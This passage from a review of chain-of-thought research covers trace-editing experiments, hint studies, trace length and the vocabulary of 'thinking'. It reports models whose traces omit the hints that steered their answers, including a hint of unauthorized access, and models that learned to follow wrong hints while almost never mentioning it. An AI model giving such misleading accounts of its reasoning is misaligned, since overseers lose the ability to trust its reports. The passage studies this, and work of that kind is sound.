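Training on swapped traces can't show whether a finished model uses the trace it writes, so researchers also change traces while a model is answering. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several ways to do this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue.

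For example, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the trace contained 20% in place of 24%, the model went on to calculate 6%. This wasn't one of the choices, so it picked 4.67%. (The right answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.)

The table shows four of the eight sets. The first two columns of figures are averages over the points where the researchers cut or edited the traces.

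| Questions | Answers changed by cutting the trace | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

An answer can depend on a trace that doesn't help. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only a point, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces, probably because they could answer more of the questions without one. These tests measure causal dependence, though Lanham and colleagues call them tests of faithfulness.

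### Putting words into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models on 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers started the model's trace with a sentence rejecting that item and let the model write the rest. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, for instance that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, while others were extreme ("I HATE HUMAN").

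Each model generated 100 lists per request with no hint, a plausible hint and an extreme hint, for a total of 45,000 lists. Without a hint, every model included the expected item more than 99% of the time. With a hint, the Qwen3 models included it only 7–14% of the time. The hints affected R1 less. It included the item in 26% of lists after an extreme hint and 44% after a plausible one.

This shows that text in a trace can steer an answer, but the test was easy to pass. The hints were instructions, which language models generally follow, and an answer could be correct without including Einstein. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a harder test, in which Qwen3 models answered factual questions using passages that contained the evidence. When researchers replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage, 39.9% to 63.6% of previously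 correct answers became wrong, depending on the size of the model. In 27.5% to 41.8% of the edited cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer, even though it still had the evidence.

The same study found that most of the trace's value comes from its last line. A model can depend on that line without using the earlier steps, like a model that copies 14 from the last line of the manatee trace.

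Edited traces also contain text that the model would rarely write by itself. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) avoided this problem by using mistakes that models had made naturally. The experiment used two versions of Olmo-3-7B: an earlier one trained to imitate examples, and the final one, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Each version wrote traces for 100 addition problems with two-digit or four-digit numbers, and Dalton then gave both sets of traces to both versions.

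| Version that answers | No trace | Traces from the earlier version | Traces from the final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

Neither version needed a trace for these sums, and both did slightly worse with one. On ten problems that both versions could solve without a trace, the earlier version's trace led to a wrong answer. Given these ten traces, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer every time and the final version repeated it seven times. So a trace can lead a model to a wrong answer on a problem it could have solved without one. Some of these repeated errors may again be copying, since a completed trace can already contain every digit of the sum.

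Ten problems are too few to show that the final version resists errors better, and Dalton found no reliable difference between the versions in how they used the traces. But this can change during training. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and found that early in training they often answered correctly while skipping or contradicting steps in their traces. The traces and answers became consistent later. On one task, finding the item that satisfies two conditions, the opposite problem persisted, with correct traces for 93% of the new problems but correct answers for only 1%.

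### Which sentences matter

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure the effect of each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, stopped the trace there, and recorded how much this altered the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score for a step is

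score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose a model gives 14 a probability of 90% after the fourth line of the manatee trace, or 88% if that line contains a wrong number. If the first three lines contain wrong numbers, the probabilities are 40% with the original fourth line and 10% with the altered one. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. The second measurement is meant to detect steps that the model could use but doesn't need, because other lines supply the same information.

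Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On the competition problems in the MATH dataset, this applied to nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asking the model again left most of its accuracy intact. A model trained on traces shortened this way kept its 88% accuracy on MATH while using 488 tokens on average instead of 732. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of a third.)

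A low score doesn't prove that a step has no effect on the answer. The measurement stops the trace right after the step, when the model may still be unable to answer. If it has to answer after reading only the number of ilea per manatee, it may give the answer 14 a low probability whether that number is 18 or 17, although every later line depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, which fits this explanation. Deleting steps is a better but imperfect test, because later steps that use a deleted step's result often repeat it.

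Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided the problem by letting the model finish. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten problems that it solved 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At every sentence, they had the model write 100 continuations. They then compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed when the model replaced it with something different in meaning.

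A few sentences mattered much more than the rest, typically those in which the model chose a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked. Calculations mattered less, because once the model had a plan, it would usually do the same calculations anyway. A different test can reverse this ranking. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations mattered most.

One of the problems is to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. A sentence that prompts the model to check the first digit could determine the answer, whereas the calculation 5 × 4 = 20 would be the same in almost every continuation.

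This gives Kambhampati's view some support. A sentence like "let's check the first digit" contains no result, and it works by changing what the model is likely to write next, much as a cue would. But the model still has to carry out the check, and the cue explains only why the model started it. The main results come from only 20 traces by one model, on problems the researchers chose because its answers varied, but an appendix applies the methods to other models.

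Dalton's work shows another way in which tests of single steps can mislead. In a separate experiment on four-digit sums, the model could not look back at chosen parts of its trace. For the final version of Olmo, hiding a statement that added a carry did about as little damage as hiding a random statement. Hiding both that statement and the one that had produced the carry cut accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% for hiding a random pair. Each statement was dispensable while the model could still see the other one. (The damage wasn't limited to the digit in question, so losing the carry probably doesn't explain all of it.)

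### When the answer stops changing

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer at each point. In traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next-largest increase. They call this point the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

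Before the boundary, many traces passed through other answers that the model held with some confidence and later dropped. After it, the text often included hedging and rechecking, but the answer almost never changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning a by-product with no effect.

They then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for problems from AIME 2025. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

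The comparison is biased toward finding that the text before the boundary matters more. When the errors came before the boundary, the researchers removed the rest of the trace, so the model had nothing left to correct them with. The model still had an intact solution to use when the errors came after the boundary, but it lost 28% of its answers when half of the later numbers were wrong, so the later text can also affect the answer.

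A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but it could have changed the answer if there had been an error. If a late check had overturned the answer, the boundary would usually have come after that check. The text after the boundary therefore contains almost only checks that the answer passed, and their lack of influence is partly a result of how the researchers found the boundary.

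The study also can't show how often traces matter, because the researchers dropped every trace for a problem that the model could answer correctly without one, and every trace that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a given layer into probabilities for the next token, to estimate at each step whether the model had already settled on the correct answer. The study compared this estimate with whether that answer had appeared in the trace yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps, though the average ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and benchmark. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal estimate had already stabilized while the trace continued. Replacing the text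 of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

This is evidence that models often write steps they no longer need, but weaker evidence that the steps are untrue. Someone who sees the answer to a sum early and then writes out the working to check it hasn't misdescribed anything.

Dalton found that answers settle late in the trace. At most 18.8% of attempts had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later point by halfway through the trace, and at most 44.4% had by 80% of the way through. Often the model could answer correctly before the trace began, couldn't in the middle, and could again near the end. A model interrupted during column-by-column addition, for example, may give the digit it was working on instead of the sum.

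The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The model could do many of Dalton's sums without a trace, and Scalena and colleagues left out cases of that kind. Dalton also required the answer to be correct, while Scalena and colleagues required only that it match the model's final answer.

### Whether the trace mentions what steered the answer

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test much like the manatee problem with the professor's note. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, some of them deliberately wrong. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including supposedly unauthorized access to the answer, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%.

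The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude with an outcome reward on difficult mathematics and programming problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of traces.

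In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a model gets a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, along with a hint that points to fish. The model writes a long argument that fish increases cancer risk, never mentions the hint, and answers "fish". The answer may well depend on the trace, since the model might choose something else if you deleted the argument or changed it to favor obesity. In that case, the hint would have influenced the answer by leading the model to write the argument, even though the trace doesn't mention the hint.

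Anthropic's researchers thought that the unfaithful traces seldom helped to produce the answers, so in many of their cases the answer probably didn't depend on the trace, and the trace didn't give the real reasons for it. They also say that their questions weren't hard enough to require a trace, and that a model might be unable to hide its real reasons on harder questions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That seems right if the trace reports other things that contributed to the answer, since no account of a decision lists every influence. But one of the paper's tests replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the answer causally depends on the trace, and the argument about fish could pass it.

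Hao and colleagues also asked the models why items were missing, with questions like "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" After extreme hints, R1 acknowledged the planted reason in 5.1% of replies, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. After plausible hints, the rates were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. In the other replies, the models gave unrelated reasons, for instance that Einstein overshadows other scientists.

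Some of these rates may be too low because they may include lists where the model had no omission to explain. In one passage of the paper, the question was asked only when the model had left the item out, but in another it was asked after all 30,000 lists with hints. R1 still included the item in 44% of lists after a plausible hint. If all of its acknowledgments came from the other 56%, its rate in those cases was about 63%.

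The omission is also in a different place than in Anthropic's study. Hao and colleagues put the reason for leaving out Einstein into the trace, where any reader would find it, and only the model's later explanation was misleading.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful traces without them. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that places on different continents can't be meaningfully compared this way, and often wrongly answered no. It said no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second.

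The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions like this one. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning toward yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on two pairs (0.04%) when it first wrote a trace of up to 1,024 tokens.

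Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention hints 75% of the time but almost never contradicted itself on the question pairs used by Arcuschin and colleagues. The two rates have different denominators because the hint study counts only cases in which something improper had influenced the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many in which the model knew the facts. The low contradiction rate shows only that this kind of inconsistency is rare in reasoning models.

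Even the inconsistent pairs might arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, and those facts actually lead it to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues concede this possibility, but they could partly detect the leaning toward yes or no in the model's activations before the trace began. They also found models that kept the same facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other.

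The hint and question-pair studies mostly cover models from 2024 and 2025. Zhao and colleagues, Scalena and colleagues, and Li, Yang and colleagues include open models from 2026, but they measure dependence and timing, not whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. Outsiders can't repeat the hint test properly on the leading commercial models because they see only summaries, and a hint missing from a summary may have been in the raw trace. The test also becomes less informative as models learn to ignore bad hints, since it counts only the cases in which they follow one.

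### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have found similar omissions in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their choices, and explain themselves with the same plausible theories that an onlooker would use.

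They also discussed an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier that is closer to the hint studies. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier set one cord swinging as if by accident. Most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning.

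Maier's participants saw a cord move and worked out how to use the movement. That was reasoning, even though they didn't mention the movement when they explained their solution. The model that adopts a professor's answer differs because the hint replaced the work of solving the problem. Failing to mention an influence therefore doesn't by itself count against calling a process reasoning. It depends on whether the influence helped the model work something out or gave it the answer.

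The comparison with people is limited because the shoppers explained their choices afterwards, as Hao and colleagues' models did when asked about Einstein, whereas a trace comes before the answer and the model can use it to reach that answer. In that respect, a trace is more like the digits someone writes down during long division, which help produce the result whether or not they describe the person's thinking.

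Unfaithfulness is stronger evidence against treating the text as a transcript of the model's reasoning. It also gives some support to Kambhampati and colleagues' suggestion that a model may not be carrying out the computations its text describes. But most of that support comes from questions with an easier route to the answer, such as a hint or a general leaning toward "no", so it tells us less about long problems where the model has no such route.

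### The case for reasoning in hidden activations

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should look for reasoning in a model's activations first. The paper compares three hypotheses, which it labels H1, H2 and H0:

- **H1:** Reasoning happens mainly in a sequence of hidden states. The text is a partial interface, which sometimes reports those states and sometimes disturbs them.
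- **H2:** Reasoning happens mainly in the written text.
- **H0:** Most of the gains come from additional computation, whatever form it takes.

These hypotheses correspond to three of the four accounts of why traces help. The fourth account, that traces act as retrieval cues, has no separate hypothesis. Retrieval cues would have to work through both the text and the activations.

Wang concedes a good deal to H2, the view that the reasoning happens in the text itself. The best evidence comes from systems that can't reach the answer without the written steps, such as those in which a model writes a problem in symbols and a conventional program solves it. Wang also cites studies in which breaking a question into parts made traces more faithful, and others in which reasoning models mentioned hints more often than ordinary models did. In Wang's view, a general case for H2 would need experiments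 that change a meaningful step while holding the amount of computation fixed. The answer should then change systematically, and extra computation without that step should not have the same effect.

As evidence for H0, Wang cites the theorems about sequential computation and the experiments in which dots replaced written steps. This evidence explains why more computation can help, but not why particular internal states are so closely tied to the results.

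The evidence for H1 is that activations can reveal whether an answer will be right before the text reaches it, and that adjusting a few internal features can improve accuracy without any written steps. Some models that pass activations forward instead of words also do better than models that write out their reasoning on tasks that involve exploring several options. Wang acknowledges that not all of these experiments controlled for the amount of computation, and proposes H1 as a default working hypothesis.

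That is a reasonable guide to where researchers should look, but H1 is hard to test as an explanation. Wang criticizes H0 because almost any gain can be attributed afterwards to more computation, and H1 has a similar weakness. If editing the text changes the answer, a supporter of H1 can reply that the edit disturbed the hidden states. Any edit must do this, since the network computes every token from its activations.

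Wang also excludes settings where success requires an explicit trace, which could rule out long sequences of dependent steps like the cup shuffles. In such a task the reasoning alternates between the activations and the text, and the question of which one it mainly happens in may not have a useful answer.

One result that Wang says would weaken H1 is a repeated finding that, with computation held equal, changes to the text control answers better than changes to the activations. Dalton's experiments on addition point in this direction. Carries were partly readable from Olmo's activations, but three methods of changing them there mostly failed. In the final version of the model, the most successful method produced the predicted sum in 12.5% of 64 test cases. A wrong written trace made the same version repeat the wrong answer in seven cases out of ten. The comparison isn't yet fair, because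 the written trace replaced an entire solution, while the internal edits targeted a single carry. Dalton may also have looked for the carry in the wrong place.

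## Whether a longer trace means more thinking

People often take the length of a trace as a measure of how hard the model thought. Some models even have a setting called "reasoning effort", which affects how long their traces can get. The idea that length measures effort can mean at least three things:

- Traces are longer for problems that take more computation to solve.
- Traces are longer for problems that take people more time.
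- If traces grow during training, the model is learning to reason.

### Length and the difficulty of the problem

Mazes are a good test of whether length follows computation, because the number of steps A* takes is an exact measure of the work a maze requires, at least for that method. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) compared the lengths of A*'s traces with those of a small model trained on correct A* traces of 500,000 Wilson mazes. On new Wilson mazes, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two, where 1 would mean that ordering the mazes by trace length gave the same result for both. On Searchformer-style mazes, a type the model had never seen, the rank correlation was 0.02, so the length of the model's trace was essentially unrelated to the difficulty of the maze.

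The ordinary (Pearson) correlation on Wilson mazes was only 0.40. It depends on the sizes of the differences as well as the order, so a few traces that were far too long could have lowered it while barely changing the ranks.

Palod and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids with no walls. It solved 5. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

In an empty grid, every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal has the same f, so the number of cells A* explores depends on how it breaks ties. Between opposite corners of a 30 × 30 grid, it might explore 59 cells or all 900. But even if it creates and closes every cell once, with five tokens per line, the trace takes only 9,000 tokens, so a trace of 32,000 tokens can't be a sensible search of that grid.

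Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace depends on how far a problem is from the training data, and that its computational difficulty matters little. The empty grids fit this well, since they are easy but look nothing like a Wilson maze. However, the researchers didn't measure how unfamiliar each maze was and compare that with the length of its trace. They showed that trace length no longer matches difficulty on unfamiliar mazes, but this would happen to any model that can no longer carry out A* correctly, because a trace with errors can be any length.

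This model had also learned its trace lengths by imitation. Other studies suggest that models with more general training adjust trace length to difficulty, though unevenly. *Critical Thinking* (2025) looked for the trace length at which a model is most likely to answer correctly, using tasks that require keeping track of a changing state. In the cup example, such a task can be made harder by adding shuffles or by increasing the number of possible cup orders. That length increased with the number of steps to track, but not with the number of possible states. This roughly fits the theory of sequential computation, since having more possible states doesn't necessarily add steps.

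The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten reasoning models on 40 tasks, each with 30 versions of increasing difficulty. Most of the models wrote more as the tasks got harder, but the smallest wrote less on harder language tasks. The researchers then joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems into single questions. If token counts measured work, a problem that takes a model 400 tokens and another that takes 600 should take about 1,000 together. None of the ten models passed this test.

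Models also write a great deal about trivial questions. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports outputs tens or hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary language models, with little gain in accuracy. It also reports that models write too little on complex problems, as the Apple researchers found when traces shrank near the point where accuracy collapsed. Across the studies it covers, accuracy tends to rise with length at first and then fall.

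### Length and human effort

The best evidence that trace length tracks human effort comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, cognitive scientists at MIT. They gave people and models the same problems and compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the models' traces. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* used seven kinds of task: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, is A taller than C?), intuitive judgments about causes, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from colored grids.

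The correlation between DeepSeek-R1's trace lengths and human response times averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the seven tasks. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC the most.

The correlation of 0.57 is more informative than the 0.97. It means that, among problems of the same kind, trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The 0.97 comes from seven points, ranging from small sums to grid puzzles. Many other quantities that are low for sums and high for grid puzzles, perhaps including the length of the question, would also correlate well with response times.

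Three letters to the journal in 2026 criticized the study, and its authors replied to each. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike but work differently, as a bird and a car do. De Varda and colleagues answered that the match is still an empirical phenomenon that needs explaining. They say the similarity lies in what the problems demand of any solver, and they don't claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

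Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of the traces by running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at several effort settings, including one with no trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. The researchers suspect that models write more about hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with long solutions.

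The result on accuracy shows that the model didn't need most of these traces. Their length could still be related to difficulty, because people also spend longer checking a hard sum that they got right the first time. But if the model could have answered without the extra tokens, it is misleading to call them the "cost" of thinking.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, followed up the disagreement about sums. They compared sums that differ in one respect: addition or subtraction, with or without a carry, two numbers or three, one digit or two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b wrote more for the version that people find harder. People were reliably slower with carries when the sums were written in digits but not in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern.

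The result of 47 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts the same 16 comparisons at three effort settings, and the setting barely changed the length of the traces on arithmetic. Still, 16 out of 16 at two of the settings is hard to explain if models just write a standard amount for every sum. Vankov and colleagues probably missed a small difference, because their comparison used only 12 sums.

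Hu and Wang's main conclusion has weaker support. They found that the match with human response times was nearly the same at low, medium and high effort settings (about 0.89 across six tasks), and took this as a sign that models learn during training how to divide their effort. But they had written that a stable match would be "uninformative" if the setting failed to change the length of traces. The setting had little effect on length in most cases, so by their own standard the stable match is weak evidence.

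An earlier result they cite is more useful because it bears on Vankov and colleagues' suspicion that models only reproduce a link between hard problems and long solutions in their training data. When researchers trained student models to imitate the traces of reasoning models, the average correlation between trace length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If the suspicion were right, the students should have picked up the link too, since their teachers' traces had it. But the students may have been weaker models. Repeating the original comparison with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without example traces, would be a more direct test.

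In the third letter, Hu suggested that traces might be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next without reflecting what it computes. De Varda and colleagues, whose defense of trace length as a measure of thinking is the best known, replied that a trace's length can be informative even if the trace isn't faithful. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network rather than in the text.

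Later studies disagree about how far the match extends. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it again when people and models had to infer the best explanation. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) tested judgments of how likely a conclusion is, given some information, and found that trace length had a correlation of at most 0.25 with people's response time for any model. Trace length was more closely related to how much people's answers varied (up to 0.50). On questions like these, a long trace may reflect how unclear the question is more than how much work it takes to answer.

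### Length that grows during training

DeepSeek presented the growth of R1-Zero's traces as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kambhampati's group, attributes this growth to the training formula. The version of GRPO it analyzes divides each output's advantage equally among its tokens. The table shows each token's share of the advantage in the earlier example, where 4 of 16 outputs were correct.

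| Output | Advantage | Share per token, 100 tokens | Share per token, 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

The formula reinforces each token more strongly in a short correct output than in a long one, which favors short correct outputs. It also penalizes each token much less in a long wrong output than in a short one, so training discourages short wrong outputs more. A model that often fails can therefore drift toward long wrong outputs, even if the extra text doesn't improve its accuracy.

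Giving every token equal credit isn't enough to cause this. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a formula that treats the output as one choice should apply the full advantage to every token. Dividing by the length makes each token in a wrong 1,000-token output count a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 100-token output.

Samineni and colleagues tested their explanation on Countdown, a game where players combine three or four numbers to reach a target. As they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, its correct outputs got slightly longer, while its wrong ones first got shorter and then much longer. When they trained the same model only on its correct outputs, output length stayed about the same.

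This supports their account, but the model whose outputs didn't grow also solved fewer problems (53.6%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO). With a smaller model the order reversed (44.0%, compared with 37.7% for GRPO). Leaving out the wrong outputs removes the length bias but also prevents the model from learning from its mistakes. A cleaner experiment would keep the wrong outputs and drop only the division by length.

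Longer wrong outputs also can't easily explain growth in a model that has become mostly right. Suppose the average output grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens while correct outputs stay at 1,000. If 78% of outputs are correct, about R1-Zero's final score on AIME 2024, the wrong ones would have to average about 42,000 tokens. For growth on that scale, correct outputs have almost certainly become longer too, even though the formula favors shorter correct outputs. Either longer traces helped the model get answers right, or something else in the training favored them.

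Among later training methods, Dr. GRPO removed the formula's division by length and by the standard deviation. VAPO, which trains a second network to estimate how well an output is going, adjusts its advantage estimates for length. Other methods reduce the reward for long outputs, or train the model to choose between a short and a long mode. Samineni and colleagues think that length penalties treat a symptom, whereas Dr. GRPO removes the division they blame for the bias. If developers can lengthen or shorten traces by changing how they average the reward, growth in trace length alone is poor evidence that a model is learning to reason.

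The same ambiguity affects comparisons of right and wrong answers. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that wrong answers on reasoning benchmarks generally have longer traces, and suggests this is because hard problems need more exploration. That is plausible, but a training formula that penalizes wrong answers less when they are longer would produce the same pattern.

### What survives

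The claim about computational difficulty holds for problems like those a model has trained on, where longer traces often do go with more steps. It fails on unfamiliar problems, where a reader would most like to know whether the model is working something out. The claim about human effort holds as a correlation on several kinds of task, but there is no agreed explanation for it. The claim about training doesn't hold as a general inference, because a biased formula can also make traces grow. To support it, researchers would have to show that the model loses accuracy when they stop its traces from growing and keep the rest of the training the same.

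## Whether to call the tokens thoughts

People who call a model's intermediate tokens "thinking" will naturally expect more tokens to mean more thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues consider this one of several mistakes that the vocabulary encourages, and their position paper asks researchers to change it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The words "reasoning" and "thinking" imply that the text is a readable record of how the model reached its answer.
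2. There is little evidence that the text is such a record.
3. The words lead users to trust wrong answers and lead researchers to pursue unproductive questions.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that neutral terms should replace these words. On the paper's project page, they suggest replacing "chain of thought" with "intermediate token generation", for example, and "thinking" with "generating intermediate tokens".

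McDermott (1976) made this complaint in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which attacked what he called wishful mnemonics, the hopeful names researchers gave to parts of their programs. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he imagines a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". Until the researcher proves that the program understands something, the name is "merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

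This advice is about the burden of proof. It leaves open whether G0034 understands anything, and a program could still be shown to deserve the better name. The advice would also have worked better on McDermott's programs than on reasoning models, because renaming the loop removes the only hint of understanding, while text renamed "intermediate tokens" still contains sentences like "wait, let me check that".

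### What "reasoning" implies

Quanta Magazine describes the basic procedure of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from each other. This functional account defines reasoning by what the steps do. By that definition, a model would reason in text if its written steps followed from one another and it used them to reach the answer.

This account doesn't require the steps to be a record, and the digits someone writes down during long division aren't one. (Nobody would call the digits thoughts either, even though the person is thinking.) So the first premise is too strong for the word "reasoning" alone. It fits "reasoning trace" better, because programmers use "trace" for a log of what a program did.

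Some philosophers set stricter conditions for reasoning. Paul Boghossian has proposed that a person who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion for that reason. A pocket calculator turns 3 + 18 into 21, but it doesn't take the inputs to support the result, so on this view it isn't reasoning.

It's hard to say what would count as "taking" in a language model. Experiments with traces couldn't detect it if it means conscious appreciation, but they are relevant if it means treating some statements as reasons for others. A model that changes its answer to the manatee problem when someone changes the number of ilea is at least sensitive to its premises, but so is a calculator, so this isn't enough. It would be better evidence if the model also rejected a step like m = A + w, where the number is right but the reason is wrong.

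The condition faces a well-known regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and so on forever. Philosophers who accept the condition therefore usually look for a kind of taking that is less than a full belief. This makes it harder to rule out that a machine could take premises to support a conclusion.

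Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the tokens lead to the solution "in some logical way", not whether models reason as people do. Their question is close to the functional account, on which the answer depends on the task. On familiar mazes, the small models trained on correct traces nearly always wrote a valid search before a right answer, while the models trained on swapped traces never did. This supports using the word "thoughts" selectively more than abandoning it.

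"Thinking" and "thoughts" are harder to defend because they suggest a mind, and none of the experiments on traces test for one.

### The "aha moment"

The most famous evidence that models think comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model generated the phrase "aha moment" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning alone had taught the model to reconsider its approach.

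That training probably didn't produce the phrase itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote words like "aha" and "wait" when given 500 mathematics questions. R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but responses containing them weren't necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which a model learned to correct itself without ever announcing its corrections in this humanlike tone.

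d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments in more than a million traces, mostly from small models that they trained with GRPO. They had GPT-4o label the traces in which a model dropped one strategy for another, which came to 6.31%. For their smallest model, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 2.57% when the trace contained such a change and 16.44% when it didn't.

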